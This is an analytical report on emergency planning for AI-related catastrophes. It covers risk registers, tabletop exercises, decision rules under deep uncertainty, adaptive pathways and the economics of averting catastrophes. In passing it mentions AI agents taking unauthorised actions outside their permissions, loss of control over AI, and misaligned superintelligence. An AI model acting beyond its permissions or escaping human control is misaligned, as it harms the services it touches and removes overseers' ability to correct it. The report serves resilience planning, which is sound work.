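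Planners who adapt a ready-made set of scenarios can leave out the one they most need. In a case study that the Office published with the scenarios, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable for studying how the health system could deploy and govern advanced AI, but it removed Open Frontier, the only scenario in which ordinary criminals with downloadable models are the main danger. A hospital planning for cyberattacks would want to include Open Frontier.

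Good signposts are also hard to find. Unauthorised actions by AI agents, like those of 2026, could occur in Open Frontier, Take-Off and on the way to Augmented Growth, so they do little to distinguish these scenarios. The lag between open and closed models is more useful. It is about 18 months in Transformation Economy and very small in Open Frontier. The *Singapore Consensus* estimate of 3 to 12 months falls between the two.

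### Four futures between abundance and extinction

Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that too much thinking about AI has concentrated on the extremes of radical abundance and human extinction. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common in systems that already have them.

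Most of these incidents would fall well below a national catastrophe, but a hundred that cost $1 billion each do as much financial damage as one that costs $100 billion. Perhaps none of the hundred would trigger a national emergency plan. A planner who prepared only for extreme events would overlook this scenario.

Jackson's four scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits. They differ in how much of the benefit is lost to accidents, misuse and disruption, and he describes the losses as fires.

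In the mildest future, incidents are occasional and small, and AI brings a significant net benefit. Most incidents are local and they rarely spread from one firm to another, so an organisation can mostly plan for its own mistakes. In the next future, incidents are larger or more frequent, and the benefits only modestly outweigh the harms. An organisation has to find out whether it can absorb several disruptions in a row without exhausting its staff and reserves.

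In the wildfire future, costs slightly exceed benefits, and damage spreads across sectors and sometimes borders. Organisations often suffer from incidents that others caused, so a plan fails if it relies on the victim being able to switch off the faulty system. The worst of the four futures is a firestorm, in which incidents follow one another and the costs are nearly catastrophic, far exceeding the benefits. Organisations then have to decide which services to keep running when there is no time to restore all of them before the next incident.

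The paper argues more broadly that countries that manage these losses well could gain a competitive advantage, which is a point about strategy rather than emergency planning. As a planning tool, the four futures complement the British scenarios, which explain why the world might become more dangerous, while Jackson varies the total damage directly. His approach is simpler, but it doesn't show who gets hurt. He compares benefits and harms for the whole world and acknowledges that one group might get the benefits while another suffers the harms.

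### The reasonable worst case

Both sets describe the state of the world, but emergency planners also need a particular event to plan for, such as the loss of a city's water supply. British planners usually start from a "reasonable worst case". UKHSA, the UK's public health security agency, defines this as the worst form a risk could plausibly take and stresses that it is not a prediction of the most likely outcome.

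The best-known collection is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is aimed at businesses, voluntary groups and professional emergency planners. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, from an earlier edition, explains that the likelihood given for each risk is the chance that its reasonable worst case will happen at least once in the assessment period. Milder versions of a risk are therefore more likely than the published figure.

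The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), named cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked these attacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. It also named election interference and a "digital resilience failure", a risk informed by the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled computers around the world in July 2024.

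*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that each of the three cyberattacks is rated "highly unlikely", a likelihood of 5% to 25%, with a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. In the water scenario, destructive software leaves a company unable to see or control its systems, and recovery takes several months.

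The label "highly unlikely" is misleading over a longer period. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 edition assessed malicious risks over two years. If that still holds, and the risk stays constant, a 5% to 25% chance every two years becomes roughly 23% to 76% over ten years. A water company choosing equipment that will last for decades should not treat the risk as highly unlikely.

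A reasonable worst case stops planners from spending without limit, since somebody can always imagine something worse. It also leaves out combinations of attacks. The water scenario involves one company, and the register has a separate rating for an attack on the police. AI could let one group attack several companies and the police on the same day. The total harm could then exceed the sum of the separate ratings, because each organisation's plan may rely on help from the others.

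Judgements of what is plausible can also be wrong. The 2017 edition of the register put the worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza at several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In her 2024 report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Heather Hallett criticised the government's reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and recommended that it assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of emergency.

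Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written questions, shows that an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. The minister replied that the 2025 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a longer-term challenge, and that the technology department kept loss-of-control scenarios in a separate AI risk register. Loss of control was not among the five new risks that the Cabinet Office named in July, or the six "spotlight" risks in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which include a "disease X" pandemic and power cuts. A local emergency planner who reads only the public material could easily conclude that exercises don't need to cover loss of control.

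### Thinking about worst cases without believing them

The American sociologist Lee Clarke argues for planning beyond what officials consider plausible. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he argues that people too often treat a low probability as a reason to stop thinking. He recommends complementing probability with what he calls possibilistic thinking, in which planners suppose that the event has already happened and ask who would be hurt and what would be missing.

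One objection to using scenarios is that a vivid story makes an event seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

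Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but readers tend to find it more convincing. If a scenario has five such details, and each has an 80% chance given those before it, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of coming true. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that people who are frightened of an outcome may pay little attention to its probability, which can lead governments to overspend on whichever disaster is easiest to picture.

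Planners can accept both arguments if they separate testing a plan from deciding how much to spend. Whether a plan would work in a given disaster does not depend on how likely the disaster is, so a vivid worst case does no harm in a test and may reveal a great deal. Spending decisions do depend on likelihood, and the people who estimate it should preferably do so before they hear the scenario. The Government Office for Science leaves probabilities out, but readers will still supply their own, and five scenarios of similar length may look equally likely to them.

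### How a tabletop exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an imaginary one. A facilitator describes the opening situation, such as computer failures at three hospitals, and the players say what they would do in their real jobs. The facilitator then introduces new events, called injects, on a prepared timetable. For example, a neighbouring region stops accepting ambulances, a supplier warns that the backups may have the same fault, or a ransom demand turns out to be from someone who had nothing to do with the attack. After each inject, the players must make a decision, and observers record it and what information the players lacked.

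Participants review the exercise afterwards, usually on the same day, while they still remember why they acted as they did. The organisers later write a report, which should assign each weakness an owner and a deadline because exercises lead to little improvement without them.

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing conflicts between plans. For example, three hospitals may each have a contract for emergency fuel with the same supplier, and the conflict goes unnoticed until all three call the supplier in the same hour of the scenario. They also reveal uncertainty about who has authority to close a network or a school. A practical drill is needed to show that a backup will restore or that a nurse can find the paper forms. Tabletop exercises also provide no evidence about how likely the event is, because the organisers decided that it would happen.

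The US government ran an early tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that a unit of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency hosted it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants concluded that a cyberattack on a system that uses AI would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. The agency published such a playbook in January 2025, mainly on how companies and government should share information about these incidents. It is unknown whether the playbook would speed up a response.

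The Cabinet Office says that Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, planned for 2027, will be the UK's biggest home defence exercise in decades, with ministers and hundreds of officials likely to take part over several days. It will test preparedness for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and cyberattack.

### What exercises found before Covid-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The official report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to meet the extreme demands of a severe pandemic.

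One of its warnings was about social care. Hospitals planned to free beds in a crisis by moving patients into care homes, but local officials doubted that the homes could cope. More than three years later, in March and April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a test for the virus. The number of outbreaks this caused is disputed.

The government acted on some of the lessons. It drafted emergency legislation that later served as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Other work slowed or stopped when departments moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office (2021) found in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that task.

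The design of the exercise also limited what planners could learn from it. Cygnus began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread. Players therefore practised coping with mass illness and death, and had little reason to ask whether testing, contact tracing or border measures could have stopped the spread earlier. Influenza spreads so fast that planners had largely given up on containing it.

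In Crimson Contagion, a US exercise that ran from January to August 2019, federal agencies and 12 states responded to an imaginary influenza virus that travellers brought back from China. The virus was projected to infect 110 million people and kill 586,000. David Sanger and colleagues described the unpublished draft report in *The New York Times* in March 2020. Officials had disagreed about which agency was in charge, states had struggled to request equipment, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes and other supplies. All three problems returned in 2020. The government had also never replaced most of the N95 masks it handed out from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

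The draft was dated October 2019, so officials had only about three months before the first American Covid-19 case, too little time to build a mask factory. Cygnus is the clearer failure, because the British government had over three years to act on its findings.

South Korea had a better experience with a tabletop exercise that its disease control agency held in December 2019, about a family who returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the participants had worked out how they would test for an unknown coronavirus and used the approach weeks later. The country had also changed its laws and laboratories after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, so only part of the credit is due to the exercise. But the case suggests that findings are most useful when participants can act on them immediately.

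### AI companies rehearse the aftermath

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

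Most of the preparation Curi describes is for political fallout. The companies assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to restrict AI, and the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to influence the measures politicians would turn to after a disaster.

Planning to limit harm would instead settle who can cut off a dangerous model in the middle of the night, how the company would warn a water utility, and which records investigators would need. Curi's account describes almost no planning of this kind, but her subject was the politics, and the companies may do such work without publicising it. OpenAI told her that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable, which could describe either kind of planning. Anthropic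 declined to comment.

A month earlier, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents, which is further evidence of a gap in the response. A tabletop exercise would quickly show that this policy was missing.

Political preparation can still serve the public. The essay *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* argues that people will demand action after a first AI disaster, and that the opportunity may be wasted or misused if no good answer is ready. The argument is sound, but it is a reason for legislators, civil servants and independent researchers to prepare proposals too, because if only the companies have drafts ready, Congress will be choosing among proposals written by the firms it is trying to regulate.

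Curi also reports that the companies, in their own planning, see freely downloadable models as a practical limit on what Congress could achieve. An exercise that ended with an order to shut down AI would therefore stop too early.

The forecast of a major event within a year deserves some caution. Industry insiders may know about dangers that outsiders cannot see, but they have also spent months imagining such an event in detail, and Tversky and Kahneman would expect this to make them overestimate its probability.

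### Keeping scenarios from becoming instructions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term information hazard for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A detailed misuse scenario poses this risk. For example, a realistic exercise about an attack on a water company might specify which equipment the attacker reached and how, and a real attacker who obtained the exercise document could use those details.

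One remedy is to restrict who can see the details. The precise scenario for ALBISTON SHADOW will remain classified, and the National Risk Register omits material from the classified assessment on which it is based.

Planners can also describe effects and leave out methods. The Government Office for Science says that criminals or terrorists could exploit the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of open models, but names no pathogen or technique. Hospitals lose little from this, because they need to know how many patients will arrive, how sick they will be and for how long, and they can learn that from a scenario about a natural or invented disease. Laboratory staff and investigators need technical detail, so organisers can give it to them separately. Leaving out methods may offer less protection over time, because AI models are getting better at filling in missing steps.

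Secrecy can also keep an exercise's findings from people who need them. The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a leaked copy, and the Crimson Contagion draft was marked as not for disclosure. Neither report would have helped anyone start an epidemic. Their sensitive content was mainly a list of things the authorities could not do, which care home managers, among others, could have used. Hallett recommended that the government publish the findings of each exercise within three months, unless national security requires otherwise.

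## Choosing measures when the probabilities are disputed

The hospital group choosing between an AI security service and training staff to work on paper found that neither was best in every scenario. A government deciding how to adopt AI faces the same problem on a larger scale. If officials agreed on the probability of each future, they could choose the policy with the best average result. But they often face deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

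### Three decision rules and an invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They show how well a country would do under each policy in three possible futures. Higher numbers are better, and zero means no change from today.

| Policy | Safe abundance | Frequent accidents | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI unprepared | 100 | 40 | −400 |
| Adopt AI with resilience | 95 | 70 | −100 |
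| Restrict AI | 40 | 35 | −60 |

Adopting AI with resilience means adding backups, drills and similar measures during adoption. These measures lower the payoff by 5 units in the safe future, but raise it by 30 if accidents are frequent and by 300 in a catastrophe. Restriction limits the damage from a catastrophe further but gives up most of the abundance.

The expected value of a policy is the average of its results, weighted by the probability of each future. Suppose safe abundance has a 90% chance, frequent accidents 9% and catastrophe 1%. Resilience then has the highest expected value at 90.8, compared with 89.6 for adopting AI unprepared and about 39 for restriction.

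The maximin rule needs no probabilities. It selects the policy whose worst result is best. The worst results here are −400, −100 and −60, so maximin selects restriction. The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the worst results and leaves out everything else in the table. Even if the worst result under resilience were −61, maximin would still favour restriction, giving up 55 units of abundance to reduce the loss in a catastrophe by one unit.

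Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also uses no probabilities but accounts for missed benefits. Regret is the difference between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded. Planners using this rule choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret in safe abundance | Regret in frequent accidents | Regret in catastrophe | Largest regret |
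|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI unprepared | 0 | 30 | 340 | 340 |
| Adopt AI with resilience | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict AI | 60 | 35 | 0 | 60 |

Resilience is therefore the minimax-regret choice. Restriction has its largest regret in the safe future, where the country would have missed 60 units of benefit.

People who disagree about probabilities can still use expected value to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that only safe abundance and catastrophe are possible, and let p be the chance of catastrophe. Adopting unprepared is worth 100(1 − p) − 400p, or 100 − 500p. Resilience is worth 95 − 195p, which is better when p is above about 1.6%. Restriction is worth 40 − 100p, which is better than resilience only when p is above about 58%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% should therefore both choose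 resilience.

### How easily the answer changes

Suppose the resilience measures work less well than planners hoped, and the result in a catastrophe is −200 instead of −100. The largest regret from resilience then rises from 40 to 140, and restriction becomes the minimax-regret choice, as it does for any result below −120. The expected-value ranking is less sensitive to this change. If only the two extreme futures are considered, resilience still has the highest expected value of the three policies for any chance of catastrophe between about 2.4% and 28%.

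In this example, planners most need to find out how much resilience would reduce the loss. They know little about this, but exercises and trials can provide some evidence, so it is easier to study than the probability of a catastrophe.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt to AI, worth 10 in the first two futures and −10 in a catastrophe. Because −10 is now the best available result in a catastrophe, the largest regret from resilience rises to 90. The halt's largest regret is also 90, so restriction, at 60, replaces resilience as the choice. An interest group could exploit this by adding extreme proposals to the list.

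None of these rules is reliable enough to settle a decision alone. If all three lead to the same policy, that is a good reason to choose it. If they lead to different policies, planners can look for the number in the table that causes the difference and try to learn more about it.

### Robust decision making

In practice, planners face far more than three possible futures, and they can often change a plan to cope with the ones in which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a five-step method for doing this, called robust decision making. It uses computer models to test plans rather than to predict the most likely future.

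1. Agree on the goals, the candidate plans and the uncertain factors, and build a model that connects them.
2. Run each plan through the model in a wide range of futures, without assigning probabilities to them. Lempert says analysts may run a model thousands or even millions of times.
3. Search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, then test it again.
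5. Show decision-makers the trade-offs between the surviving plans and let them choose.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) examines a water plan from the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. The plan worked well if the climate stayed the same. Researchers tested it in 200 futures with declining rainfall, varying factors such as urban growth and the price of imported water. They counted the plan as failing if it cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost.

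The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. It was likely to fail when three things happened together: rainfall declined sharply, climate change had a large effect on imported water, and less water seeped into the groundwater basin. If the agency could add water-saving and storm-water projects whenever its five-year average reserve fell below a set level, the plan failed in about 30 futures. If the agency instead made every proposed improvement immediately, it avoided almost all of the failures.

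These results come from a simulation and do not show how the plan performed in real droughts. The agency also expected many of the local projects to be cheaper than importing water, so preparing for the worst futures cost it little in the others, which is likely to be true of few AI policies.

A bigger obstacle to using the method for AI is the lack of a good model. Engineers understand how water moves through a basin, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities lead to attacks or accidents. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios to design AI policies. This could reveal weaknesses that a handful of written scenarios would miss, but it won't reveal an important route to harm that the model leaves out.

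### Adaptive pathways

In the California study, much of the benefit came from letting the agency change its plan later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method centred on such changes. Planners first work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objective. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call these conditions adaptation tipping points. A sea wall, for example, might be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre.

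Planners then identify which actions could replace the current one at each tipping point and draw the possible sequences in a diagram like a metro map. They choose what to do first, avoid ruling out options they may need later, and agree on the signals for switching to another action. The method requires someone to measure sea level, but not to predict when it will have risen by half a metre.

The 2013 paper applied the method to water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. It produced a long-term adaptive plan and concluded that the approach was worth further testing and use.

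*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) combined pathways with robust decision making for Lima's water company, SEDAPAL, which was considering 14 projects costing about $2.7 billion. The study sorted the projects into those that would be useful in any future and those the company could defer until water demand, river flow or the feasibility of other projects made them necessary. It concluded that the company did not need every project and could save 25% of the investment cost, or more than $600 million. This estimate dates from the end of the study, so it does not show whether the company later built the right projects at the right time.

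London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, offers some evidence of how such a plan works over time. The Environment Agency reviews the plan regularly, and in 2023 it moved the deadline for raising some defences to 2050, 15 years earlier than before. The agency expects to choose a long-term replacement for the Thames Barrier by 2040 because the replacement may have to be ready by 2070.

The 30 years between those dates are the lead time, the time an action takes from the decision until it works. Lead times for large projects can be very long. The Netherlands took about half a century to complete a programme to strengthen its flood defences after a disaster, according to ClimateChangePost. A trigger is only useful if it leaves at least as much time as the action needs.

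### A pathway for AI in hospitals

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies cannot rely on a single forecast of AI progress through 2030 and recommends controls that depend on conditions and change as evidence arrives. The sketch below shows how a hospital group could do this, using invented triggers and lead times.

| Action | Trigger | Lead time |
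|---|---|---|
| Keep paper procedures and tested backups | None: start now | 6 months |
| Prepare staff and supplies for a month without computers | Two regional outages of more than a week in one year | 9 months |
| Disconnect AI agents from critical systems | An agent acts outside its permissions at any hospital | 1 hour, after practice |
| Build a separate, simpler network for emergency care | In tests, a leading model completes an entire attack on a hospital network | 3 years |
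| Give AI a larger role in emergency care | Two years without unauthorised actions, and staff pass a drill without AI | 1 year |

The trigger for the separate network comes too late. If downloadable models are still at most a year behind the leading ones, attackers anywhere could have the capability at least two years before the network is ready. The automated attack that Google reported suggests that AI may already have met the trigger.

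The hospital group could start building now, or it could choose an earlier trigger for similar projects in future. It could also do the slow but cheap work in advance, such as designing the network and agreeing contracts, and delay most of the spending. If the lead time is still too long, it needs a temporary measure that works sooner.

The last row is a trigger for relaxing a restriction. Haasnoot and her co-authors call the equivalent in their method an opportunity tipping point. Without such a trigger, a precaution can stay in place long after the reason for it has gone, and patients may miss out on better care.

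Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use triggers, which are capability levels at which they require stronger safeguards (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). But these triggers are internal and treat each kind of hazard separately. A hospital might not know how a company would respond to a crisis they both had to handle. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it.

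Public rules can lack clear triggers too. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that it is unclear what information would lead the European Union to add an AI system to its list of high-risk systems, or remove one.

The threshold is hard to set because errors in either direction cause problems. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. Companies also have a reason to avoid specific triggers, because a published commitment makes it harder to change their plans.

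### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Decision rules and pathways usually deal with one problem, but governments face several possible catastrophes and pay for all their preparations from the same income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may therefore do better by averting only some of them, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

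Their simplest example has two periods, today and the future. Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so the same loss of consumption reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

If society averts neither catastrophe, future consumption is a quarter of today's, and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it averts one, consumption is 0.65 today and 0.325 in the future, and welfare is −4.62. If it averts both, consumption is about 0.42 in each period, and welfare is −4.73. Welfare is therefore highest when society averts only one, though averting both is still better than averting neither.

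Assessing the catastrophes separately gives the wrong answer. If the other catastrophe remained a threat, society would pay up to 40% of its consumption, more than the 35% cost, to avert either one. But after paying the full 40% to avert one, it would give up only another 33% of what remains to avert the second. The first project makes people poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It also makes them richer in the future, so preventing another loss is worth less.

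A second potential catastrophe can also make averting the first more valuable. Society would pay at most 33% to avert the first if it were the only one, but up to 40% if the second remained. This is because a society that expects to be poor for some other reason has more to gain from avoiding a further loss. The result holds if people are sufficiently risk-averse, as most economic models assume.

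Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven catastrophes, including a major virus, nuclear terrorism and severe climate change. The amounts society would pay to avert each one alone add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven. With moderate risk aversion, the best choice was to avert five and leave out climate change and earthquakes. With higher risk aversion, climate change was worth averting, but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes were not. Martin and Pindyck call the estimates speculative, and they do not include AI, so the way the choice changes with risk aversion is more informative than either list.

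Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for small projects. A hospital can decide whether to buy paper forms without considering nuclear terrorism. The problem arises when one programme, or many small ones together, take a noticeable share of national income. It is also a reason to favour measures that help with several catastrophes, because society pays for them only once.

### How much to spend on AI's existential risk

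In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how large one such programme should be. Unlike most harms in emergency plans, the event in his model kills everyone. He assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and that the danger comes once, after about ten years.

If society spends x, the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

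δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy and about 180 times average yearly consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

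Jones finds that society should keep spending until the lives another dollar would save, on average, are worth no more than the consumption given up.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
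| Counting a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, generally because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

These figures are probably too high, because the March 2025 version of the model appears to count only one year of lost consumption, even though the spending lasts for ten. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

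If all ten years count and everything else stays the same, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the questions were not limited to the next decade. Large spending may therefore still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than in Jones's cautious baseline. The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

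The effectiveness values are also guesses, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human goals) would harm people. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

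*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even at a risk of around 1%. This is the most that society would pay for guaranteed safety, which real spending does not provide. The baseline also assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes survival much more valuable.

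### Does the choice of futures decide the answer?

Critics can object that whoever chooses the futures largely chooses the policy. Suppose a planner adds a fourth future to the invented table, in which a natural pandemic arrives that AI could help to stop. In that future, adopting unprepared yields 20, resilience 30 and restriction −150. Maximin now picks resilience, because restriction's worst result has fallen to −150. Supporters of restriction might not have thought to include this future.

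The objection is correct, and it also applies to methods that use probabilities, because leaving out a future amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Planners can respond by opening the choice of futures to challenge. They can publish the list, let opponents add to it, and make sure that each policy faces at least one future in which it does badly. If the same policy still looks best, the original choice of futures probably did not determine the result.

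Planners should also avoid treating the share of tested futures in which a plan fails as the probability that it will fail. The California researchers tested only futures with declining rainfall, which was a sensible way to find weaknesses in the plan, but it meant that nearly 120 failures out of 200 did not imply a 60% chance of failure. Tests also can't include futures that nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to review plans regularly even when no trigger has been met.

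### Can a large enough loss justify any expense?

A related objection is that someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Suppose the catastrophe in the invented table were a thousand times as bad under every policy. If we considered only the two extreme futures, resilience would beat unprepared adoption when the chance of catastrophe was above about 1 in 60,000. Restriction would beat resilience above 0.14%, compared with 58% before. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to rule out such small chances, so the size of the imagined loss would decide the policy.

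A decision depends on how much of the loss a measure prevents. If the catastrophe were a million units worse under all three policies, each of the three rules would still select the same policy as before. Anyone who wants money for a measure therefore has to show that it would work, not just that the disaster would be large. This only partly answers the objection, because even a tiny effect on an enormous loss can look valuable.

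Economic models also put limits on the loss. Jones gives each life a finite value, and in a third of his simulations the optimal spending is zero. Martin and Pindyck add a budget constraint, so people who worry about different catastrophes cannot each claim half of national income. But Martin and Pindyck's model also requires that the tail of possible losses is not too heavy. Without that assumption, the calculation breaks down, so the model cannot be used to refute someone who believes the tail is heavier.

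The objection is strongest when future generations are included. Counting one future generation nearly doubled Jones's baseline figure, and some philosophers would include trillions of possible people. How much weight to give those people is an ethical question and part of a wider dispute over precaution.

The case for many resilience measures does not depend on the probability of catastrophe, because they also help with smaller disasters. With the invented figures in the table, resilience does better than unprepared adoption even if catastrophe is impossible, as long as the chance of frequent accidents is above about 14%.

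## How resilience is engineered and measured

Whether a resilience measure is worth buying depends largely on how much damage it would prevent, so planners need a way to measure that damage. In a hypothetical example, an ambulance dispatch centre relies on AI to transcribe emergency calls, rate their urgency and recommend which ambulance to send. A dispatcher approves each recommendation.

### The resilience curve

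Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a widely used measure in a 2003 paper on making communities more resilient to earthquakes. They plotted the quality of a service over time as Q(t), where 100% is full service. The loss is the area between full service and actual service, from the shock at t₀ to full recovery at t₁:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Suppose a faulty update disables the dispatch centre's AI. Staff switch to telephones and paper, and service drops to 40% of normal. It then improves at a steady rate and returns to normal after 10 days. On a graph of service over time, the shortfall is a triangle, so the total loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days, equivalent to three days with no service.

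If the centre had trained its staff to work without the AI, service might have dropped only to 70%. Halving the depth of the drop halves the loss to 150. A tested spare system that cut the recovery to five days would also reduce the loss to 150. Doing both would reduce it to 75. A planner who assessed the two measures separately and added the savings would wrongly conclude that together they eliminate the loss.

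The two measures save the same area, but they are not equally good for patients. Service never falls below 70% with training alone, but stays below that level for two and a half days with the spare system alone. If delays become much more dangerous below 70%, training is the better choice.

The area doesn't show this difference because it counts every lost percentage point as equally harmful. A 5% reduction in service for 60 days and three days without ambulances both come to 300 percentage-point-days. Dispatchers could probably manage the 5% reduction by delaying the least urgent cases, but they couldn't manage three days without ambulances that way. Planners can account for this by setting a minimum level of service and recording how long service stays below it.

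### Hollnagel's four abilities

A resilience curve describes a disruption that has already happened or been simulated. The safety researcher Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, instead asks what an organisation can do before, during and after a disruption. He names four abilities and gives assessors questions about each. The table applies them to the dispatch centre.

| Ability | What it means | At the dispatch centre |
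|---|---|---|
| Respond | Know what to do and when, and have the means to do it | Switch to paper within minutes and keep it up for days |
| Monitor | Notice changes that could soon affect the work | Track how often dispatchers overrule the AI |
| Anticipate | Consider developments further ahead | Ask what happens if the supplier withdraws the model |
| Learn | Change behaviour after experience | Revise training after each outage or near miss |

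Assessors rate each ability on a six-point scale from "excellent" to "missing". Hollnagel does not combine the ratings into a single score, and the right balance between the abilities depends on the organisation. For a fire brigade, for example, responding well matters more than predicting the distant future. In his judgement, every organisation puts some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating.

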